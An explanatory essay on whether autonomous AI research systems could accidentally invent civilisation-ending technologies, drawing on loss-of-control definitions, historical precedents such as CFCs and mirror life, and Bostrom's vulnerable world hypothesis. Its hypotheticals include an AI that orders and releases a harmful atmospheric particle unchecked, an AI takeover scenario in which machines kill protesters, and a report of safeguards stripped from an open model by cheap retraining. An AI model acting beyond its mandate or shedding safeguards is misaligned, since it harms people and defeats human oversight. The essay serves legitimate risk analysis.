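# Could autonomous AI systems invent catastrophic technologies by accident? The argument and its link to the Great Filter

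## What would it mean for an AI system to originate a dangerous technology by accident?

The "accidental apocalypse" argument is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) systems doing research with little supervision could create a technology able to ruin civilisation, although no human meant them to. Most of the wider debate about catastrophic risk from AI concerns people using AI as a weapon, or a very capable AI turning against the people who built it. The accidental scenario requires neither, because a company or a government could set a system to work on something useful, such as a better battery, and the research could produce a disastrous technology.

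Accidental invention fits awkwardly into the usual categories of AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. A system that discovers a catastrophic technology while looking for a better battery may have operated exactly as intended until then.

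### The terms of the argument

An autonomous AI system carries out long tasks and chooses its own intermediate steps, with little or no human review. Unlike a chatbot that answers a chemist's question, such a system might take a goal and, within a week, read the literature, write and run simulations, and pick the next line of work. Autonomy depends as much on how people use the system as on the software. The same AI model is much less autonomous when an engineer approves each step than when a firm lets it run for a week.

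An AI system originates a technology when it arrives at something new that no human specified, rather than helping someone build what they already wanted. The line is blurry because every research goal specifies something. Someone who asks for a material that keeps buildings cool has specified its function, and the system comes up with the material. For this argument, the system originates the danger if nobody asked for the dangerous property or had it in mind.

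Knowledge or tools are dual use if they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A ban on "dangerous research" would not solve the problem, because dual-use research may look harmless to outsiders until it is finished.

Misuse means a person or group deliberately using AI to cause harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use the word a little more broadly, for any unethical use, with malicious use as the clearest case. A catastrophe can be misuse even if an AI system originated the technology by accident. For example, a system might stumble on a hazard during harmless work, and its owners might publish the finding, which a terrorist group then uses to cause a catastrophe.

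Loss of control, at its core, means AI systems acting against their developers' wishes in ways the developers cannot stop, but definitions vary considerably. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition from RAND, an American policy research institute, requires only that human oversight fail to constrain an autonomous AI adequately, with unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares RAND's wording with several others and finds no common definition.

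Whether the battery-seeking system is a case of loss of control depends on the definition. Its owners could have switched it off at any time that week, but they saw no reason to. This may well count as loss of control under RAND's definition, because oversight failed, but not under the narrower definitions. Safeguards that guarantee a working off-switch would not have helped.

Many accounts of AI catastrophe assume superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as warning that such an AI would wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations". Harm as a side-effect is similar to harm by accident, but an AI system would not need to be superintelligent to invent a dangerous technology by accident. A system could be outstanding at materials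 science, mediocre at everything else, and still discover a dangerous material. The accidental argument therefore assumes less about the AI's abilities, but more about the technology it invents. A superintelligence might overpower every human attempt to stop it, whereas an ordinary research system could not, so its invention would have to be catastrophic because of its own properties.

### Three accidental routes

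An accidental route is a path to catastrophe in which no human intended the harm. There are at least three such routes, each illustrated below with a hypothetical example.

In the first case, the hazard is a by-product of harmless research. A shipping company asks an autonomous system for a coating that keeps algae off hulls. The system tests thousands of candidates in simulation and then in a laboratory. The best one also poisons plankton at concentrations too low for the trial to measure, and it never breaks down. The company coats its fleet with it, and its competitors do the same. The coating is in every ocean by the time marine biologists trace the collapse of fish stocks to it.

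In the second case, the system builds the hazard as a means to a harmless goal. A government asks for the cheapest way to lower dangerous summer temperatures. The system designs a reflective particle for the upper atmosphere and, to reduce the number of flights, picks a version that stays aloft for many decades. It places the orders and schedules the release. Harvests fail in the dimmer light, and nobody can remove the particles.

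The two cases differ in whether the dangerous property helped the system reach its goal. The hull coating would work just as well without the poison. The particle's long life, however, is both what makes it dangerous and why the system chose it, since the plan would cost far more with a shorter-lived particle. Better testing might have caught the coating's toxicity. More capable planning could make problems like the particle worse, because a better planner finds more of these dangerous ways to cut costs.

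In the third route, many interacting systems produce the hazard without anyone deciding on the overall result. For example, thousands of AI systems might buy, sell and store electricity across a continent, each for a different owner who has asked for lower bills. The systems repeatedly adjust to one another's methods until the grid depends on a scheme of automatic control that no engineer designed or understands. If that scheme fails, no power station can restart, because each needs a signal from the others.

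Zwetsloot and Dafoe supplied the standard vocabulary for this third kind of case. They objected that analysts were dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents, and so looking only at the last step, when a person abused the technology or a machine went wrong. They proposed adding a "structural" perspective on how a technology changes the situation in which everyone acts. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one much-debated reading, its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring about the war, even though the trains ran as intended. They argued that in such situations, changing any one agent's behaviour leaves the risk roughly the same.

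Later writers have extended the idea to catastrophe. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single human or automated agent being the cause. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, separates accidents, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, from systemic harms that emerge from the actions of many agents. He then considers how several harms could interact to do far more damage than they would separately. He claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study, and he assumes that AI becomes part of research and development and leads to many new technologies. A slow version of the idea appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which defines loss of control to include gradual changes in which AI systems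 gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

The third route fits the word "originate" least well. The continental control scheme is new and no human specified it, but no single AI system invented it either. Much of the literature on structural risk concerns wages, markets or deterrence and involves no new invention, so it supports the accidental argument only where interacting systems together produce a new technology.

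### Whose intention makes it an accident?

In the reflective particle example, neither the officials nor the system intended to cause a famine. But the system did select a particle that nobody could remove, and selected it because it was long-lived. Whether the famine was an accident depends on whose intention counts, and on whether the question is about the famine itself or the choice of particle that led to it.

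Researchers call an AI "misaligned" when it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. Bengio and colleagues note that these may be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, which do not always agree. They also describe a small experiment in which a system acquired a purpose no human gave it. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, always placing the coin in the same spot. When they later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to a location instead of collecting the coin. An AI's "goal" or "intention" in this sense describes its behaviour and implies nothing about its inner life.

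*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) is the fullest attempt to sort catastrophes by intention. It divides events that kill all or almost all humans into five categories. An event is unintentional if no intent to kill lay behind it. The other four categories depend on who held the intent: a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI itself. The categories are exhaustive, and placing each scenario in the first one that fits makes them mutually exclusive.

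Their example of the unintentional case is a scenario of economic displacement. AI takes over business correspondence in 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. Some jurisdictions grant robots legal rights, and AI advisers, later joined by AI politicians, take over much of government. From 2030 robots overtake people in nearly all remaining work, so machines become the main producers and consumers. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines rises in some regions. Humans protest, but they have too little money and too few votes to have much influence, and most of them starve within a few years.

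This story contains no dangerous invention. It shows that people could die without anyone intending their deaths, but it doesn't show that an AI could invent something that kills them. It also isn't a clear case of unintended death, because the machines kill some humans who rebel "as pests", and a reader could fairly say the machines intended to kill them.

The two definitions differ most over AI intent. Critch and Tsimerman class a killing that an AI intends as intentional, even if no human wanted it. The definition of an accidental route considers only human intentions, so it counts the same killing as an accident. Critch and Tsimerman also borrow the doctrine of transferred intent from criminal law, under which the whole event counts as intentional if someone sets out to kill a few people and nearly everyone dies as a result. If the climate system had planned to kill some protesters who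 were blocking its launch site, and the method had spread and killed millions, they would class the catastrophe as intentional, while the officials who commissioned the cooling scheme would truthfully call it an accident.

Some researchers would drop the word "accident". Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that it suggests an effect nobody could have predicted, and so excuses developers who took an obvious risk for private gain. In his view, most of the extinction risk from AI is structural, like climate change, and "a known side-effect is not an accident". Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, replied that everyone calls the Three Mile Island nuclear failure an accident, although the official inquiry assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger, another respondent, based the distinction on whether the developers intended the bad outcome. He would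 also count it as an accident if a would-be dictator lost control of his AI, because the dictator's wishes made no difference to what happened.

Byrnes and Bensinger make the stronger case about the word "accident". An accident can be foreseeable, reckless and somebody's fault, as long as no human sought the harm. But Krueger's complaint is still valid when applied to prevention. If the hull-coating company skipped a longer trial because a rival was about to launch, a more careful AI would have removed only part of the danger. Byrnes also conceded that some catastrophes could be neither accidents nor misuse. His example was a war with advanced AI on both sides, in which humanity dies in the crossfire even though each system did what its generals wanted.

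### The argument in five premises

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Technologies exist that could ruin civilisation and that nobody has yet discovered. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a technology that by default destroys its discoverers a "black ball".)
2. AI systems doing research would reach at least one of them.
3. A system that reached one would proceed with it, although no human wanted the harm.
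4. The result could be made real, as a physical object or as working software, on a scale large enough to matter.
5. Defence would come too late.

If all five premises hold, an AI system could originate a dangerous technology by accident. The three routes rely most heavily on different premises. The by-product route needs only a weak form of the third premise, since the system has only to miss the danger and carry on. The route through a harmless goal needs a much stronger form, because the system must choose the dangerous step. When many systems interact, the fourth premise is easy to meet because the systems already run the grid or market in question, and nobody has to build anything further.

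The argument needs all five premises to be true, so its conclusion is very sensitive to modest doubts about any of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give the whole argument about a 33 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, the figure drops to about 3 per cent, and at 10 per cent each to one in 100,000. These estimates have to assume the earlier premises because the premises are not independent. A technology that is easy to defend against would not ruin civilisation, so anyone who fully accepts the first premise has already accepted much of the fifth.

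The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely improbable that lifeless matter ends up as a civilisation spreading visibly through space. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, proposes AI as a candidate. Some writers cite the filter as outside support for the argument, reasoning that if it lies ahead of humanity and works through technology, an accident of this kind is more likely than our own history would suggest.

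## Has well-meant research produced unforeseen dangers before?

Researchers have done serious harm by accident many times, but no such accident has yet threatened civilisation as a whole. The historical cases mainly support the third premise, that a discoverer would carry on despite the danger, because human researchers have done so. They also show how a mistake in one laboratory can reach the rest of the world, either because people copy and distribute the product or because it spreads by itself.

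### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in an experimental test code-named Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15, the largest of any American nuclear test. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Department, count about 665 islanders who received excessive doses of radiation. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. The test was hardly well-meant research in the usual sense, but nobody intended to harm the islanders, and leading physicists had predicted the yield.

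The usual explanation is that the bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers wrongly assumed that one of them, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, repeat this account and use the test as a dramatic example of a scientific model that left out something important. Many experts believed this explanation for decades, but it now appears to be wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern computer codes at Los Alamos show only a small contribution from lithium-7. A colleague at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with separate codes. Bates and Chadwick can only speculate about the real cause, and they think nobody may ever fully understand it.

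The high yield also explains less of the harm than most accounts suggest. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the designers had calculated an upper limit of about 15 megatons for safety planning and sent it to the test's scientific leaders eleven days before the explosion. The inhabited atolls would have received fallout even at the predicted yield, since a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud of nearly the same size. The choice of site made the fallout worse. Bravo exploded over a coral reef because its instruments needed solid ground, and the shattered reef fell back quickly as radioactive debris. The planners knew that firing from barges in deep water would reduce this local fallout, and they used barges for four of the six tests, but for Bravo they gave priority to the measurements.

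Bravo therefore combined an unexplained error with a risk that the planners had partly understood and accepted. The error was also limited, because an explosion stops when the bomb's fixed supply of fuel is spent.

### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Two inventions by the American engineer Thomas Midgley were sold as ordinary products and did far more widespread harm. In 1921, while working for General Motors, Midgley found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from "knocking", a fault in which the fuel ignites unevenly. Doctors already knew lead was poisonous, and several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in the 1920s. In 1926, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General still found no good grounds for a ban, although it asked for more research. Cars spread lead through cities for decades, and the lead damaged children's brains at doses many experts had considered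 safe. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Leaded petrol is a weak precedent for the argument that AI could invent catastrophic technologies by accident, because lead was already known to be poisonous and people warned about it early. Krueger's remark that a known side-effect is not an accident applies well to this case.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a better precedent. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and leaks could kill people. Midgley's team found that CFCs could replace these gases without the risk of fire or poisoning. But CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, more than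 forty years after the invention. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987, governments agreed to cut production, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

Midgley's team looked for the dangers they knew from older refrigerants and found none in CFCs. More testing of the same kind would have found nothing wrong, and nobody at the time had much reason to think about the stratosphere. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them reach the ozone layer, much as the hypothetical cooling particle was attractive because it stayed aloft for decades.

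Luck played a part as well. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that if industry had developed similar compounds with bromine instead of chlorine, the world could have faced a catastrophic worldwide ozone hole by the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

### Dangers that scientists examined in advance

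Scientists have sometimes checked whether their work could cause a catastrophe before taking the risk. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might start runaway nuclear fusion in the air and burn up the atmosphere. He took the problem to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled the episode in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

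A nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere alight only if fusing nitrogen nuclei released more heat than the very hot air lost as radiation. Three Manhattan Project scientists set out the calculation in a 1946 report, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. They concluded that the heat lost would always exceed the heat released, so that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

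Their margin shrank as the temperature rose. At the hottest point that worried them, energy losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, and an error as large as the one in the Bravo forecast would have wiped out that margin. But only a bomb far larger than any then under consideration could reach such temperatures, and even then a further kind of energy loss would stop the reaction. They still asked for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. By then the United States had exploded its first atomic bombs, relying on earlier versions of the calculation. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, watched the first test in July 1945 and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

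In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could build copies of themselves from the material around them. If such machines escaped and kept copying themselves, they might consume the living world. Drexler later played down this danger, known as "grey goo". In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that nobody needs to build such machines. Manufacturing systems that don't replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient, as Drexler (2004) explains in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. A small factory cannot spread out of control if its tools are fixed in place and it cannot feed itself from its surroundings.

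Drexler and Phoenix did not claim that runaway replicators are physically impossible, and someone could still try to build one on purpose. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* also describes grey goo as unlikely but possible, although this is not an independent check because Phoenix was the centre's research director. The argument that an accident is unlikely depends on the safe design also being the easier one. If it is, an AI system asked for cheap manufacturing would have no reason to choose replicators. The argument does not apply where the dangerous design is cheaper.

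The most recent case is mirror life. Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one version of each. Researchers make mirror-image molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, which could help drugs last longer. Some had hoped to eventually create a whole mirror-image bacterium.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned against creating mirror bacteria. They argued that these bacteria would probably evade many immune defences, which recognise molecules by their shape, and many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Several of the 38 authors had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis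 changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The group published a 299-page technical report with the article and estimated that the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. Jack Szostak, a co-author, also thinks it is "quite some ways off", and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates ranging from 10 to 50 years.

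The warning has since reached governments and international bodies. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news, describes a 2026 warning from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers and a July strategy from RAND for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. Specialists met in Singapore on 28 September 2026 to discuss the risk. Proposals include refusing to fund work on creating mirror life and limiting the help AI systems can give with it, but nobody proposes banning all mirror-image molecules.

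No mirror organism exists, so the danger is still a prediction. A mirror bacterium would have fewer usable nutrients, and British scientific advisers have noted that its reversed structure might make it harder for the immune system to detect but also worse at infecting cells. Even so, this is the best example of researchers seeing a possible catastrophe in their own harmless-looking goal and stopping early. They had years to think and could read each other's work.

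### Why a clean record proves little

Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024) reports the physicist Sean Carroll's suggestion that dangers like mirror life may explain why nobody has detected alien civilisations. Humanity has survived all of its research so far, but that is limited reassurance, because nobody would be left to examine the record if an accident had killed everyone.

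Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, describe an observation selection effect. They imagine that some natural disaster sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years, and that Earth has been extremely lucky. The inhabitants of any surviving planet would see a long history without such a disaster, just as we do. So the length of our history cannot, by itself, show that such disasters are rare.

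They used the date of Earth's formation as evidence because this effect would not distort it. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is rather late for a habitable planet. If disasters were frequent, few regions of space would survive long enough for late planets to produce observers, so most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. In their model, the chance that a region survives to time t is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between disasters. They combined this with estimates of when habitable planets form, and ruled out any τ below 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9 per cent confidence. They therefore concluded that sterilising catastrophes happen at most roughly once per billion years.

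*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* claims that this reasoning has a fundamental error. The model counts disasters from the Big Bang onwards, including those before a planet exists. This makes sense for a collapse of space itself, which would ruin the region for good, but much less for hostile alien robots, also on Tegmark and Bostrom's list, because they would sooner colonise existing planets than wait aeons for a new one to form.

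The bound, even if correct, covers natural disasters. Tegmark and Bostrom say it does not generally apply to disasters that become possible only after someone develops a technology, such as engineered microbes or nanotechnology. A planet could be safe for billions of years and then become unsafe within a decade of an invention.

Particle accelerators are an exception, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom assume that any dangerous collisions would occur naturally at least a thousand times as often as in accelerators, which lowers their upper bound on the risk from accelerators to one in a trillion per year. CFCs had no such natural counterpart, and mirror bacteria and most new materials that an AI system might design would have none either.

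The technological record is also very short. If a technology has a constant yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and we ignore selection effects, eighty years without one would rule out only a yearly chance above about 3.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Even at a risk of 1 per cent a year, which would be alarmingly high for a catastrophe, there is about a 45 per cent chance of going eighty years without one.

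The lack of past catastrophes is still some evidence that research rarely causes them, because selection effects hide only the accidents that leave no observers. We would know about a research accident that killed a tenth of humanity, and there has never been one. (Even if the covid-19 pandemic began in a laboratory, which remains disputed, it killed well under 1 per cent.) If researchers often discovered technologies of mass death by accident, we should expect to have seen some that killed many people but not everyone, unless such technologies almost always kill either few people or everyone.

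### When the safety calculation may be wrong

If history cannot settle whether a new technology is safe, a calculation might. Ord and colleagues pointed out a limit to what any such calculation can establish. An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the chance assuming that the argument contains no serious mistake. The overall probability also has to include the case in which it does:

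P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second half of the formula comes to one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering the report's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total, because nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

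Ord and colleagues had evidence that mistakes are common enough to matter. They cited a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also examined a safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, which put the chance of one disaster scenario at less than two in a billion per year. The study's argument had about 30 steps, so if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case ignored observation selection effects.

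One objection is that uncertainty could just as easily make the true risk smaller. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster.

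The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit this is very difficult, and their figure of one in a thousand was only an illustration. If the chance were one in a billion instead, the possibility of a mistake in the argument would add only one in a trillion to the total risk. A flawed argument for safety also doesn't make the thing dangerous. The collider's safety argument was flawed, yet Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected version still put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

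Several independent arguments can make a safety case more reliable. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced any harmful ones. And if they were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The collider would be dangerous only if all three arguments failed. Even so, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one co-author spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure they had made no mistake.

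*Probing the Improbable* is probably wrong about lithium-7, but this doesn't affect its main argument, because the Bravo forecast was wrong whatever the reason. Ord and colleagues also allowed for flaws in their own argument. They calculated that even someone who thought it 90 per cent likely to be flawed should raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

### Accidental discovery and deliberate construction

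Experts do miss hazards, sometimes for decades. It is much less clear that anyone could accidentally build something that ends civilisation, and nuclear weapons are the main reason for doubt. The discovery behind them was a surprise. In 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, expecting to find elements of similar weight, but found barium, which is much lighter. This was the first clear evidence that they had split the atom. But to turn the discovery into a bomb, a wartime government spent about two billion dollars and employed more than 100,000 workers, and the project's leaders knew what they were making. If catastrophic technologies usually need that kind of effort, an AI system looking for a better battery might discover a dangerous principle, but it would be unlikely to build the weapon by accident.

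Factories made CFCs in huge quantities because people wanted refrigerators and spray cans, and nobody had to intend the damage to the ozone layer or even know about it. This makes CFCs the closest historical match for the argument about accidental catastrophe. A useful AI-designed product with a hidden flaw could spread in the same way, but to end civilisation it would have to do its damage much faster than CFCs did or be much harder to withdraw.

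## Could technologies exist that would ruin civilisation once found, and would AI find them sooner?

The argument about accidental invention depends on there being undiscovered technologies more dangerous than any in the historical record. Nobody can check this directly, because it concerns technologies nobody has thought of yet. Philosophers and scientists have instead asked what such a technology would be like, and whether a civilisation that invents things faster is more likely to be ruined by one.

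### The urn of inventions

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has drawn many balls so far, most of them white and none black. Bostrom thinks this was luck, since nobody has been especially careful about what to invent.

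Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, but Szilard could not have known that when he had the idea. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the expelled students would have guessed at the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. No one could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Sooner or later, people with a grudge or a delusion would have started destroying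 cities.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this case. It holds that if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point acquire capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the world's present condition, and it has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve global problems of cooperation, especially when national security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, with many acting out of self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

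Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, but still far from extinction. He chose this threshold because he wanted to know when drastic preventive measures would be justified. Someone could therefore accept his hypothesis and still doubt that any invention would end civilisation permanently.

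Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation isn't necessarily doomed, because it might leave the default condition in time.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways a technology could ruin the civilisation that invents it into four types. In Type 1, mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it. Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be an example. The easier an attack is, the less damage each one has to do to ruin civilisation. A bomb that anyone could make in an afternoon would count as Type 1 even if it destroyed only one city, because hundreds of people would probably use it.

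In Type 2a, a technology gives powerful actors a strong reason to do something catastrophic. During the Cold War, each superpower could hide submarines that would survive a surprise attack and strike back. If an invention had made submarines easy to find, whoever struck first might have escaped retaliation, and fear of being struck first could have been enough to start a war. In Type 2b, a great many actors each do a little damage because they benefit from it. Bostrom's example is a world where greenhouse gases warm the climate by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3, while fossil fuels remain cheap and convenient. The hypothetical electricity grid run by thousands of AI systems has a similar structure.

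Bostrom added Type 0 to cover ruin by accident. A Type 0 technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering the technology leads by default to devastation that nobody wanted. He describes this as the limiting case of Type 1 because it requires no ill-intentioned people. Normally responsible people can cause the devastation by going ahead after an ordinary amount of scrutiny.

### Ruin by bad luck

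Type 0 is the closest match for the accidental route, but Bostrom defines it narrowly. He considers a world in which the wartime physicists were wrong about the atmosphere and the first atomic test set it alight. Nobody would have intended that outcome, yet he doubts that it fully qualifies as Type 0. If the physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of ignition and needed another ten years of study to settle the matter, they would have wanted to wait. But they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Rivalry would then have been partly to blame, and the disaster would belong under Type 2a.

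A true Type 0 disaster comes from bad luck. The people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all been cooperating, because they believed that the benefits outweighed the costs, and they were wrong. Bostrom's cleaner example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. He considers the chance negligible, unless the analysis has a hidden flaw. (Even here he sees some rivalry, since nations compete for scientific prestige and may build more accelerators as a result.)

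The hypothetical hull coating could fall under either type. If the shipping company would have launched it even without competitors, and its tests were as thorough as anyone thought reasonable, the collapse of fish stocks is a Type 0 disaster. If the company cut a trial short to beat a rival, the disaster is partly a failure of coordination. Both are accidents, but better agreements between companies would have prevented only the second.

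Bostrom also assumes in his definition that someone weighs the risks and decides to proceed. An autonomous AI system could go ahead without anyone doing so, as the hypothetical climate system did. "An ordinary amount of scrutiny" might then mean very little scrutiny by people.

### Why discovery might outrun defence

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote a book on neural networks and later stopped working on them, has developed the idea with AI as his main concern. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) starts from the claim that any deep enough understanding of reality is dual use. Quantum mechanics made modern semiconductors and much of molecular biology possible, and it also underpinned nuclear weapons. He doesn't see how anyone could have had the benefits without the danger. In biology, too, people who learn to control a process to improve it can often use that control to make it worse.

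He admits that this is a rule of thumb. He thinks logic alone cannot tell us whether deeper understanding does more good than harm overall, because the answer depends on how our particular universe works. So far, deeper understanding has brought a thorough mix of both.

If superintelligence arrives and greatly accelerates science, it will speed up the discovery of threats as well as cures, but the ability to defend against those threats won't automatically grow at the same rate. Society often responds to new dangers through laws, inspections and shared standards, which can take institutions years to change. Even in the successful effort to protect the ozone layer, thirteen years passed between the chemists' warning about CFCs and the agreement to cut production. During a delay of that length, 26 major technologies would arrive if the world produced two a year, and 260 if it produced twenty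 a year.

Nielsen's greatest fear is a "recipe for ruin", which *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) defines as a simple, cheap set of instructions that a person or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Whether something counts as one depends on what else exists at the time. A germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune, and a missile is less dangerous if a missile shield already exists. But he thinks some recipes could be "dominant", meaning that almost no defence would work whatever else people had invented. One example would be a cheap way to create a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he finds logically possible but implausible. He worries more about self-replicating machines.

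Most of Nielsen's recipes need someone to follow them deliberately, which makes them closer to Type 1 than to Type 0. His argument is therefore better evidence that dangerous knowledge might exist than that an AI system would release it by accident. He does describe one accident, in which researchers in the 2000s made a mouse virus far more lethal without meaning to, but the result remained a laboratory finding.

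Others doubt that AI would speed up discovery much, because science depends on many facts that someone has to observe, some of them over long periods. Even a large number of brilliant machines might therefore help little. Nielsen takes this objection seriously, but he expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks, for example by using robots to collect data, and expects new ones to appear. The experiments that slow discovery may also reveal hidden dangers, so a system that worked faster by doing without them could be more likely to cause an accident.

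### Why obedient AI would still be dangerous

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the central safety problem is how much power AI systems confer, whether humans or the systems themselves end up using it. Many researchers instead see the central problem as "alignment", the work of preventing misaligned AI. But making a system obedient does not remove its ability to discover devastating technologies.

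Nielsen gives several reasons why safeguards inside the AI would not hold for long. One is that they are cheap to remove. Researchers led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model, and it then gave far more help with dangerous biology. Another is that some groups will not want the safeguards, including armed forces and people who believe that no truth should be off limits. Nielsen also argues that safeguards are harder to define than the goal "understand reality as deeply as possible", because people will always disagree about what an AI should refuse to do.

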